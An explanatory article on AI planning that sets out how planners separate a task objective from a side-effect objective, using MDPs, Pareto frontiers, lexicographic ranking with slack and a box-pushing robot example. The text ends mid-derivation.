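# Separating the task objective from the side-effect objective in AI planning

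## Tasks, side effects and what it means to separate them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. A planner takes a model of the world and a description of a task and returns a plan, such as a delivery route, a timetable for the gates of a dam, or a series of pushes that gets a box across a room. It looks for the best plan that achieves the task by some measure, usually time, money or energy. Anything the designers left out of that measure does not affect the result. If the measure is time and the fastest way to move a box is over a clean rug, the planner will choose that route even if this dirties the rug.

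Researchers call the dirty rug a negative side effect. One remedy is to give the planner two separate objectives. The primary objective is the assigned task, with its own reward or cost. The side-effect objective measures unwanted effects, which the planner tries to reduce within a stated limit. Whether this slows the task depends first on whether some plan is both the fastest and the least harmful.

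### Markov decision processes

The usual model for this work is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. It lists the states the world can be in (where the robot stands, where the box is), the actions open to the agent, meaning the robot or program that acts, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also puts a cost on every action. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, use a variant with a start and a finish, the stochastic shortest path problem or SSP, which suits errands like moving a box:

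$$M=\langle S,A,T,C,s_0,G\rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking $a$ in $s$. The start state is $s_0$, and $G$ is the set of goal states, where costs stop.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state:

$$\pi:S\to A$$

This is more than a route. If the box slips and ends up somewhere unexpected, the policy still has an action for that state. The value function gives the expected total cost of following a policy from a given state onward:

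$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}C(S_t,A_t)\;\middle|\;S_0=s,\pi\right]$$

An optimal policy makes that cost, counted from the start, as low as possible:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\min_{\pi}V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

Many papers maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which only flips the sign. They often also discount later rewards by a factor below 1, so that sums over an infinite future stay finite.

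An MDP can have several optimal policies. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out that these policies all share one value function, so the task gives no reason to prefer one over another. Some may still do much more damage than others.

### Effects that the model leaves out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) narrows this definition to effects that the agent's model leaves out.

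What counts as a side effect depends on the task. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). An agent hurrying from one point to another may break a vase on the shortest path, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A general rule against breaking things would forbid both.

A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalise knocking it over, but can't do the same for side effects nobody anticipated. Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that designers formalise "perform task X" when they should write something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

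The 2020 overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives three reasons why the constraints get left out. First, side effects are hard to identify in advance. Second, agents often work in different places from those where they were tested. For example, the problem of robot vacuum cleaners catching the hair of people lying on the floor emerged only after deployment in Asia. Third, some effects are bad only because somebody minds them, and what people mind varies between individuals and cultures. Engineers also leave out detail deliberately, planning with reduced models because large ones make planning slow. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) deals with the side effects of this simplification.

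These problems can arise even when the task is well chosen. Self-driving cars in Boston, instructed not to hit obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The instruction was sensible, but the cars' software lacked the information that edging forward startles birds. Engineers later added it.

Some side effects are avoidable and some are not. Let $N(\zeta,E)$ be the probability of the side effect when the agent follows the trajectory $\zeta$, a sequence of states and actions, in the environment $E$. The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues counts the side effect as avoidable if some policy completes the task with

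$$N(\zeta,E)=0\quad\text{for every trajectory }\zeta\text{ of that policy,}$$

and as unavoidable otherwise. A car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles has an avoidable side effect if one dry road leads to its destination, and an unavoidable one if every road has puddles.

The definition ignores how much the harmless plan delays the task. Splashing counts as avoidable even if the only dry road is ten times as long, though many passengers would rather take the shorter road and splash. So a side effect can be avoidable even when nobody would want the plan that avoids it. Asking how much delay to accept makes sense only for harms that people can tolerate to some extent, and Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

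### Three routes past a rug

The rug comes from the same 2022 paper, in which a robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible and its model says nothing about what the box does to a rug on the way. Put some illustrative figures on it. The robot has three routes:

| Route | Time | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 10 minutes | 6 units |
| Along the edge of the rug | 12 minutes | 2 units |
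| Around the rug | 15 minutes | none |

The rug damage is avoidable because the third route causes none. Suppose also that someone has told the planner what the damage is. The model then has two cost functions, one for minutes and one for damage, and every policy $\pi$ has two values, $V_T^{\pi}$ for time and $V_D^{\pi}$ for damage.

With a single objective, any two policies compare: one is better, or they tie. Two objectives take that away. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that the values then give only a partial ordering, because one policy can win on the first objective and lose on the second. What survives is Pareto dominance. A policy dominates another if it is no worse on either objective and better on at least one. In terms of costs, $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ when

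$$V_T^{\pi}\le V_T^{\pi'}\ \text{ and }\ V_D^{\pi}\le V_D^{\pi'},\ \text{ with at least one of the two strict.}$$

The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto frontier. On a graph with minutes on the horizontal axis and damage on the vertical axis, the three routes are at (10, 6), (12, 2) and (15, 0). All three are on the frontier, which drops steeply and then flattens out. A fourth route that took 14 minutes and did 3 units of damage would be dominated by the edge route at (12, 2), which is both faster and less damaging. A planner could discard the fourth route without knowing how people weigh time against damage.

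The slope of the line is the extra time needed to keep each unit of dirt off the rug. The second route takes 2 minutes longer than the first and leaves 4 fewer units, or half a minute per unit. The third takes 3 minutes longer than the second but leaves only 2 fewer units, or a minute and a half per unit.

A frontier with three points is easy to inspect, but real frontiers can be extremely large, as *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Whatever the frontier's size, the robot can take only one route, so something has to pick a point. There are three common ways to do this.

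A weighted sum turns damage into minutes at a fixed exchange rate, the weight $w$, and minimises the total:

$$\min_{\pi}\; V_T^{\pi}(s_0)+w\,V_D^{\pi}(s_0)$$

A cap $c$ sets an upper limit on expected damage and looks for the fastest policy beneath it:

$$\min_{\pi}\; V_T^{\pi}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_D^{\pi}(s_0)\le c$$

The third way ranks the objectives. A strict ranking is a lexicographic order, after the way a dictionary sorts words by the first letter and looks at the second only to break ties: damage counts only among the policies that are already the fastest. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened the ranking with slack, the largest loss on the higher objective that one accepts in order to improve the lower. With slack $\delta$ on time the planner solves

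$$\min_{\pi}\; V_D^{\pi}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_T^{\pi}(s_0)\le V_T^{*}(s_0)+\delta$$

where $V_T^{*}(s_0)$ is the time of the fastest policy, here 10 minutes. Slack of 0, 2 and 5 minutes selects the three routes in turn. For a planner that must commit to one route, the settings line up as follows:

| Setting | Over the rug | Along the edge | Around the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, in minutes per unit of damage | below 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1.5 | above 1.5 |
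| Cap on damage, in units | 6 or more | from 2 to just under 6 | from 0 to just under 2 |
| Slack on time, in minutes | less than 2 | from 2 to just under 5 | 5 or more |

Two routes tie when the weight is exactly 0.5 or 1.5. Every route in this example is best at some weight, but that isn't true of every frontier. A planner that can choose between routes at random can also reach averages of the three points.

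The three methods reach the same routes but require different things from the person who sets them. Setting a weight means deciding how much dirt matters relative to time before anyone has seen the options. Roijers and colleagues object that weighing hypothetical trade-offs in this way can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. The rug example supports this, since most people could quickly pick one of the three routes but would struggle to say how many minutes a unit of damage is worth. Roijers and colleagues were responding to the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that a single number, accumulated over time, can express everything we mean by goals. They grant that several objectives can often be combined into one number in principle, but argue that doing so may still be impossible at planning time, impractical, or unwise.

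A cap needs no exchange rate, but it gives the side-effect objective priority over the task, because any policy that respects the limit beats any policy that breaks it. Under a cap of 2 units, a forty-minute plan that does 2 units of damage beats a ten-minute plan that does 3. Too tight a cap can also leave a problem with no solution, whereas a solution exists under mild assumptions when the objectives are ranked with slack, which Miura and colleagues count as an advantage. If a wall closed off the way around the rug, a cap of 1 unit would leave the robot with no plan, while ranking with slack always leaves at least the fastest plan.

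Slack is measured in the units of the task, so it can be read directly as the maximum number of extra minutes the robot may take. It also addresses the main objection to strict rankings, which Wray and colleagues call too rigid because they rule out even very good trade-offs. With no slack, for example, the robot would cross the rug to save one second.

### Three senses of "decoupled"

People who say that a planner separates or decouples its objectives may mean any of three things.

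In the most modest form of separation, one planner works with two reward or cost functions, one for the task and one for side effects, and never merges them in its model. Saisubramanian and colleagues see this as making the trade-off easier for users to understand and control. They also point out that when the agent learns about a new side effect, the update cannot corrupt the part of the model that describes the task. Hayes and colleagues add that separate objectives help whoever has to investigate an accident. Suppose a robot has smashed a vase, and its owner wants to know why it did not swerve. With a single merged score, the owner learns only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner learns that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase to practically nothing but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and can dispute that trade-off.

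In a stronger sense of separation, each objective has its own planner. In the actor-designer framework of *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), an actor plans the task without knowing about any side effects, and a designer, typically a person, changes the environment so that the actor's plans do less harm. For example, the designer rolls up the rug, and the robot still pushes the box straight ahead. The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes this arrangement as having "decoupled objectives". Removing the rug moves the fast route from (10, 6) to (10, 0), an improvement that choosing among the three original routes can't achieve.

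The remaining sense of separation describes the planning problem rather than the software design. Two objectives are separable in this sense if one can optimise the task first, then reduce side effects among the remaining plans, without doing worse on either objective. Neither measuring the objectives separately nor using two planners guarantees this. The three-route example records minutes and damage separately, but this does not reduce the conflict between them. Two planners can also conflict if the rug is nailed to the floor.

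### When the two objectives separate without loss

The condition for a lossless separation is short. Some task-optimal policy must also have the least possible side-effect cost. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that complete the task. The restriction matters, since a robot that never moves does no damage to anything. Then the condition is

$$\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}V_T^{\pi}(s_0)\;\cap\;\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}V_D^{\pi}(s_0)\neq\varnothing$$

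The set of fastest policies and the set of least harmful policies must overlap.

The rug example fails this test. The only route that takes 10 minutes does 6 units of damage, and the only route that does no damage takes 15 minutes. The two sets have no plan in common, so every plan either takes longer than 10 minutes or does some damage.

If the way around the rug also takes 10 minutes, two routes tie for fastest, and one of them is harmless. The harmless route, at (10, 0), dominates both of the others, so the frontier shrinks to a single point. This happens whenever the condition holds, because a policy that minimises both objectives is at least as good as every other policy on each of them. There is then no trade-off, and the harmless route is optimal under any positive weight and under a ranking with no slack.

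The planner still has to consider damage, because time alone doesn't distinguish between two ten-minute routes, one of which ruins the rug. A damage cap of 6 units or more leaves the same tie. Considering only damage is no better, because circling the rug twice before delivering the box is also harmless. The overlap guarantees that a plan good on both counts exists, but finding it takes a second step. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) gives a method for certain pairs of objectives. The method first prunes the MDP to a set of strategies that includes all those optimal for the first objective and possibly others. It then optimises a modified second objective within that set, and the resulting strategies are optimal for both original objectives in lexicographic order. This takes two runs of standard software, and the running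 time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

The condition can fail even when the damage is avoidable, as in the original example, where the objectives conflict. It can also hold when some damage is unavoidable. Suppose a doormat lies across the only exit, so that every route does one more unit of damage, and the way around the rug takes 10 minutes. That route is still the fastest and, at 1 unit, still the least harmful, so the objectives separate without loss.

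Saisubramanian and colleagues write that in many problems, the policies that are optimal for the task and the policies that avoid side effects may be distinct sets. They address this with slack. With each extra minute of slack, more policies count as good enough for the task, until one of them avoids side effects. In the rug example, this takes 5 minutes of slack, the difference between the fastest route and the fastest route that leaves the rug clean.

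## A box-pushing robot that accepts a limited loss on its task

In the three-route example, five minutes of slack keep the rug clean only because someone has specified how the box affects the rug. A newly deployed robot doesn't have this information. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed a way for the robot to learn about the damage while it works and then replan, with a limit on how much slower the task may become. Their paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, and the 2022 paper that introduced the rug extends it.

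The method covers a restricted class of side effects. The harm must follow immediately, and every time, from a single action in a single state. It must not be safety-critical or stop the robot from finishing the task. Dirt on a rug meets all these conditions.

### Why the task comes first

One reason to rank the objectives is that they have different units. Pushing the box takes time and cleaning the rug costs money, and a ranking avoids converting between the two.

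Another reason to keep the penalty separate is that it leaves the robot's tested task model unchanged. As Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, changing a deployed system's reward function means evaluating the system extensively for new risks, and perhaps taking it out of service. Some of this evaluation is still needed with a separate penalty, because the robot's behaviour changes. For example, a robot that starts going around the rug takes routes that nobody has watched it take.

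Slack also limits the robot's loss on its task, whatever it learns about the rug, whereas a weighted sum sets no limit because a large enough penalty can outweigh any delay. The robot can also continue its task when harm is unavoidable, while under a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh the agent stops operating.

Of these reasons, only the limit on delay requires ranking the task first. A cap on damage also measures minutes and dirt separately and leaves the task reward unchanged, but it doesn't limit the delay. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to settings where the user already ranks the task above avoiding side effects, and they don't argue for that ranking in general.

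Some evidence suggests that users will accept a delay. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports an Amazon Mechanical Turk survey with 183 valid responses for each of two products: a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall, and a self-driving car that brakes harshly and gives a bumpy ride over potholes. Respondents were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, to avoid these side effects, and were more willing to do so for the car. However, the delays were hypothetical.

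### A second reward function

The robot starts with an ordinary MDP, $\tilde M=\langle\tilde S,\tilde A,\tilde T,\tilde R\rangle$, whose single reward function $\tilde R$ describes the task. The tilde marks the robot's own incomplete model. The augmented lexicographic MDP adds a second reward function, a ranking and a slack:

$$M=\langle S,A,T,[R_1,R_2],o,\delta\rangle,\qquad o=[o_1,o_2],\quad o_1\succ o_2,\quad \delta\ge 0$$

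The states $S$, actions $A$ and transition probabilities $T$ are unchanged. $R_1$ is the original task reward $\tilde R$, and $R_2$, also written $R_N$, is the penalty for side effects. The symbol $\succ$ means that the task, $o_1$, ranks above reducing side effects, $o_2$. The slack $\delta$ limits the loss on the task, as in the rug example, but here a learned penalty replaces the known damage.

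Because the model copies its states and actions, the robot gains no new abilities and cannot detect anything it could not detect before. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) assumes that the best policy for the task in the robot's model is also best for the task in the real environment, and that the side effect correlates with features already in the model. The method depends heavily on the second assumption, because without that correlation the robot cannot link the side effect to anything in its model.

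### From feedback to a new plan

The robot collects feedback about harm, fits a penalty function to the feedback, and replans. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | How the robot gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The robot picks states and actions at random, and a person gives the exact penalty for each | People can rarely put an exact number on harm |
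| Approval | The robot picks in the same way, and a person approves or rejects each action | Judging an action in isolation is hard |
| Corrections | A person watches the robot follow its usual plan, stops it before a harmful action and names a better one | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the whole task a few times, and the robot marks every action of its own that differs as harmful | The robot learns nothing about places the person did not visit |
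| Exploration | The robot tries random actions and receives the penalty for each | Trying things out can be dangerous outside a simulator |

The person giving approval either rejects every harmful action (strict) or rejects only those that cause severe harm (lenient). In the three exploration settings tested, the robot takes a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise follows its usual plan. It uses these trials only to learn penalties, and computes its final policy afterwards.

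The robot learns from approval, corrections and demonstrations that an action is bad, but not how bad it is. The robot therefore records a penalty of zero for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty $k$ for all others. In the experiments, $k$ is the largest penalty in the problem.

The robot cannot realistically get feedback on every state, so it generalises using random forest regression, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box-pushing experiments, the regression uses two features, whether the robot is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on. Feedback from one corner of a rug therefore applies to the rest of the rug and to any other rug of the same kind. With three kinds of surface, the robot has only six combinations of features to learn about, although the grid has 225 cells.

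The robot then puts the learned penalty into the augmented model and solves the model with a lexicographic version of LAO\*, a search algorithm that can handle plans in which the robot may revisit a state.

### How much slack is enough

A user can simply choose the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids the side effect altogether. It needs to know which actions do harm, so the robot can run it only after learning about them. It works as follows:

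1. Set $\delta=\infty$.
2. Solve the original model for the task alone, and record the optimal value from the start, $\tilde V_1^*(s_0)$.
3. Disable every action that causes the side effect, by setting its transition probabilities to zero:

$$\hat T(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\tilde T(s,a,s') & \text{if } N((s,a),E)=0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. Check whether any policy still completes the task. If none does, return $\infty$.
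5. If one does, solve the reduced model for the task alone, and record its optimal value $\hat V_1^*(s_0)$.
6. Return the difference, $\delta=|\tilde V_1^*(s_0)-\hat V_1^*(s_0)|$.

The absolute value makes the formula work for rewards and costs alike.

In the three-route example, the best plan for the task alone takes 10 minutes. Disabling every push that touches the rug rules out the straight route and the edge route, leaving the 15-minute way around. The slack is the difference, 5 minutes. Saisubramanian uses the same figures to illustrate slack, with an accepted range from 10 to 15.

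The algorithm treats 2 units of damage the same as 6. If a wall blocked the way around, the algorithm would return $\infty$, even though 2 minutes of slack would still allow the edge route, which would cause 4 fewer units of damage.

When several policies within the slack do equally little harm, the planner picks the one that is best for the task, so having more slack than necessary doesn't slow the robot down. With 8 minutes of slack, the robot would still take the 15-minute route and leave 3 minutes unused.

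### Is it really the minimum?

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove by contradiction that the algorithm returns the minimum slack when the harm is avoidable. If the slack were too small, the robot would do harm, which could happen only if the algorithm had missed a harmful action or failed to find an optimal policy, and by assumption it did neither. To rule out a slack that is too large, they only repeat that the algorithm disables all harmful actions and solves the model optimally, so the reader has to fill in a step.

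The step is short. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that complete the task without any harm. Written in costs, the solution of the reduced model is the cheapest of these:

$$\hat V_T=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_0}V_T^{\pi}(s_0)$$

A slack of $\delta'$ makes a harmless policy available exactly when some policy in $\Pi_0$ costs no more than $V_T^*(s_0)+\delta'$. This is the case exactly when

$$\delta'\ge\hat V_T-V_T^*(s_0)$$

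The algorithm returns the smallest $\delta'$ that satisfies the inequality. No smaller value works, because it would require a harmless policy with an expected cost below the minimum for harmless policies. So the claim is correct, provided that slack means a limit on the expected cost of the whole plan.

The proof also requires exact solutions and a correct list of harmful actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when planning is approximate. A list learned from feedback can omit harmful actions or include harmless ones. If the robot has not learned that the edge of the rug gets dirty, the algorithm returns a slack of 2 minutes instead of 5, and the robot takes the edge route. If the robot wrongly marks a patch of bare floor as harmful, the algorithm may return too much slack or report that harm is unavoidable.

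"Harmless" is also a demanding condition when actions can go wrong. Suppose a push sometimes sends the box sideways. A route right beside the rug then risks dirtying it, so the robot must keep its distance for the policy to count as harmless. The estimate must allow for that detour, however small the chance of a slip.

The experiments use a discount factor of 0.95, which changes the meaning of the number the algorithm returns. If the robot takes one action a minute, the 10-minute route costs about 8.0 at that rate and the 15-minute route about 10.7, so the algorithm would return roughly 2.7 instead of 5. That figure is correct for a planner that discounts in the same way, but it will mislead a user who reads it as minutes.

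A bigger problem is that the algorithm computes the minimum slack for the whole plan, while the lexicographic planner allows each state only a small share of it. The slack can therefore be correct for the plan as a whole but too small for this planner. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two tiny box-pushing problems. The robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, at an extra cost of 5, and the slack was also 5. With the lexicographic planner, the robot still dirtied the rug, even with a perfect model of the side effect, because the cost of wrapping falls on a single action and exceeds the share for any one state. On 15×15 grids, it dirtied the rug in about 97% of runs, even with slack equal to 25% of the task value.

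### The box-pushing and driving experiments

The 2022 paper has better results for the lexicographic planner. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested it in two simulated settings, each with five layouts on a 15×15 grid, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution.

In the box-pushing setting, every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box incurs a penalty of 10 on one kind of surface, 5 on another, and none on the remaining surface. In the driving setting, crossing a cell has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle incurs a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. The car can always avoid splashing by slowing down, so a route of 20 cells with three puddles needs at most 3 units of slack.

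As reference points for the results, a robot that never learns about side effects gives the upper bound on harm, and an "oracle" robot with a perfect model of side effects gives the lower bound.

When the harm was avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples, since each one identifies an acceptable action in a state the robot visits. Random queries and strict approval reduced harm substantially with 500 samples. Lenient approval did less well because it gives the robot no information about mild harm. Demonstrations were the least dependable, though still better than no feedback. They include too few examples of harmful actions and don't distinguish mild harm from severe. The person may also demonstrate a route that takes longer than the slack allows, which the robot can't follow even if it has learned from it. The three exploration settings gave similar results, and in each the robot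 learned enough within a reasonable number of episodes.

The budgets were generous. For human feedback they went up to 7,000 queries, far more than the owner of a household robot would answer.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared their method with a weighted sum, which they adapted from the relative-reachability work of Krakovna and colleagues. The robot maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_t,b_t)$$

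where $r$ is the task reward and $d$ measures how far the current state $s_t$ deviates from a baseline state $b_t$, the result of doing nothing. They tried values of the weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which had given the best trade-off in training. The original method rests on assumptions that don't hold in their setting, so they computed the deviation from a harm model learned through random queries. This version performed poorly at every feedback budget. With a perfect harm model, however, it did much better and sometimes came close to the oracle. I would not read this as strong evidence against weighted sums, since the quality of the harm model clearly accounts for much of the gap.

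In a later paper from the same group, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) went back to a weighted sum. They kept the penalties of 0, 5 and 10 but added them to the task cost, with both weights set to 1. In a simulated city where the robot could not avoid damaging some grass, the average task cost was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 49.2, or 36% higher, for one that had learned about them. A slack of 15% would have ruled out any policy with an expected cost above about 41.5. The robot would then have had to damage more grass, unless someone decided that protecting the grass justified more slack.

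Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimate on problems with avoidable harm. Harm tended to fall as slack increased, while performance on the task changed very little. In the rug example, 40% of the estimate is 2 minutes, which is enough for the edge route and prevents 4 of the 6 units of damage. The damage doesn't fall further until the slack reaches the full 5 minutes. A grid has many more routes than the three in the rug example, so harm can fall more gradually there.

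The effect on the task was small partly because of the test problems. The estimated slack was typically within 15% of the expected task cost, whereas keeping the rug clean in the three-route example requires a slack of 50%. Users will notice the delay when the harmless route is much longer.

Saisubramanian and colleagues reused the 15% figure for box-pushing problems in which the robot could not avoid harm, because the algorithm returns no finite slack for those problems. Most kinds of feedback performed about as well as before, but strict approval got worse because it records the same penalty for mild and severe harm, and the robot now had to choose between them. If one route crosses three cells of the severe surface and another crosses four cells of the mild one, the true penalties are 30 and 20. Strict approval records every rejected action as 10, so the robot compares 30 with 40 and takes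 the more harmful route. When a clean route is available within the slack, the robot avoids both surfaces, so recording them as equally harmful does no damage.

### Where the method fails

The most basic failure occurs when the robot's state leaves out the floor surface. The designers had no reason to include it, since the surface does not affect how fast the box moves. Without it, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish a push on the rug from a push on bare floor, so it receives conflicting feedback about what it treats as the same action.

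Suppose that a fifth of the pushes in the feedback are on the rug, with a penalty of 10 each, and that the rest have no penalty. A regression that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of push will predict the average penalty, 2, for every push. At one push a minute, the straight route has a predicted penalty of 20, the edge route 24 and the way around 30. The robot will go straight over the rug however much slack it has, because that route takes the fewest pushes.

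Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the surface from the box-pushing features, and puddles and pedestrians from the driving features. Learning got worse in both settings. More feedback of the same kind can't fix this, because the state lacks the necessary information. Engineers could add the missing features, but as Srivastava and colleagues note, a larger state can make planning the original task take too much computation.

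A similar difficulty arises when harm builds up over a trip. A passenger may tolerate one splash but not ten, and a penalty on single actions can't capture that unless the state includes a count of earlier splashes. Srivastava and colleagues handle such cases with a finite state controller, a small machine that summarises what has happened so far and predicts the severity of the harm. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) instead trains a model on whole trajectories, and reports that the model also beats the previous best approach on harm tied to single actions.

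Feedback can also mislead a robot whose state is detailed enough. After a correction, the robot treats every action except the one the person named as unacceptable. If the person says "go left around the rug", the robot records going right as harmful too, even if going right would be just as safe. Corrections, demonstrations and exploration also collect samples along connected paths, so they sample some parts of the room much more than others. Exploration mostly covers the area around the robot's usual route. This did little harm in the experiments, because the states in that area are often the ones that matter for the task, but it leaves the robot poorly prepared for a long detour.

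Anand and Saisubramanian try to reduce such biases by letting the robot choose where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. Their method groups similar states into clusters and asks more often in clusters where recent feedback contradicted the robot's predictions. It then chooses a feedback format based on how informative each has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. In simulation, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested. The simulated people were always accurate when they answered, so the method has not yet been tested with the errors real people make.

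More learning or more slack can't prevent harm that every possible path causes. If a rug covers the whole floor, the robot has to push the box over it, and even the best policy can only minimize the damage. To prevent it, someone would have to change the room, for example by putting a protective sheet over the rug.

Even when the harm is avoidable, removing the last of it may not be worth the time. The planner uses as much slack as it needs to reduce harm, however small the reduction. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot avoids all harm with slack equal to 50% of the task's optimal value, but would incur an expected penalty of 3 with slack of 25%. Avoiding that penalty means giving up another quarter of the optimal value. In the rug example, the last 3 minutes of slack prevent 2 units of damage. If the edge route did only a tenth of a unit of damage, the algorithm would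 still return a slack of 5 minutes and the robot would go all the way around.

They suggest showing the user solutions for a range of slack values and letting the user choose. For the rug, the options would be a 2-minute solution that leaves a little dirt and a 5-minute solution that leaves none. The user then has to judge how much time a clean rug is worth, which the ranking had seemed to make unnecessary.

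### Harm that should not wait its turn

Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that their ranking may have to change when side effects are safety-critical, because people will then expect the agent to put preventing harm before doing the task well. If the damage in the three-route example were injury to a person, a robot with 2 minutes of slack would take the edge route and hurt someone, because the harmless route takes 3 minutes too long. More slack would help in this room, but the harmless route might take even longer in another. If safety ranked first, avoiding injury would not depend on a time limit.

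A single robot may need both rankings. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*

A 2025 paper describes a planner for cases in which the order of the objectives depends on the context. It computes a separate policy for each context and combines them into one policy that can't trap the robot in a loop. A delivery robot could then rank speed first in an empty corridor and safety first near people. The planner takes the contexts and their rankings as given, or infers them from expert data. According to the paper, choosing them is partly an ethical decision, which often rests on the subjective judgement of experts.

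## Limiting the loss in each state or over the whole plan

A user who gives the box-pushing robot five minutes of slack is limiting the time it can lose over the whole errand. A planner that picks the best action for each state separately can't apply this limit directly, because it would have to know how much time the robot loses in all the other states. Wray and colleagues instead give every state the same small share of the slack, called the local slack. Their planner is simple and fast, but it rules out most useful detours. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, apply the limit to the expected total time lost. This allows any detour that fits within the slack, but the best plan may then require the robot to choose some actions at random.

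### Solving one objective after another

The algorithm of Wray and colleagues, lexicographic value iteration, builds on ordinary value iteration. This standard method starts with a guess at the cost of finishing from each state and improves the guesses until they settle. Written with costs, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing as well as possible on objective $i$ is

$$Q_i(s,a)=C_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_i(s'),\qquad V_i(s)=\min_{a\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a)$$

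where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $A_i(s)$ is the set of actions still available when the planner gets to objective $i$. Each sweep through the states shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$, a hundred sweeps remove more than 99% of the initial error.

The ranking works through the sets $A_i(s)$. For the task, every action is available. When the task values have settled, the planner discards each action that loses more than the local slack $\eta_i$, and it optimises the next objective using only the actions that remain:

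$$A_{i+1}(s)=\{a\in A_i(s):\;Q_i(s,a)-V_i(s)\le\eta_i\},\qquad \eta_i=(1-\gamma)\,\delta_i$$

Suppose the robot in the three-route example chooses its route at the start and the planner ignores discounting. The three choices then lose 0, 2 and 5 minutes. A local slack of 2 minutes would allow the first two choices, and the planner would pick the edge route because it does less damage.

Limiting the loss this way takes little more computing than a weighted sum. Wray and colleagues timed both on road maps of ten American cities. On the smallest problem, Chicago with 400 states, their algorithm took 3.3 seconds and the weighted sum took 1.5. On the largest, New York with 3,608 states, their algorithm took 16,219 seconds and the weighted sum took 14,522. A version of their algorithm for graphics processors solved the New York problem in 526 seconds.

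In these tests, the planner chose routes for a car that can drive itself on main roads. For an attentive driver, it put travel time first, with 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where the car could take over. It put fatigue first for a tired driver. On a map of central Boston, it chose a more direct route for the attentive driver and a longer one where the car could drive itself for the tired driver.

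### Why the shares add up to the slack

The factor $1-\gamma$ in the local slack comes from a geometric series. Let $V^*$ be the lowest possible task cost from each state, and let $Q^*$ be the corresponding value of each action. A policy $\pi$ that takes a slower action in state $s$ loses

$$\ell(s)=Q^*(s,\pi(s))-V^*(s)$$

This counts only the loss from the current action, as if the robot took the fastest route from then on. If the robot loses more time later, the total loss is the current loss plus the discounted loss from the next state onward:

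$$V^\pi(s)-V^*(s)=\ell(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\left[V^\pi(s')-V^*(s')\right]$$

Applying the same equation to the next state, then to the one after it, and so on, gives

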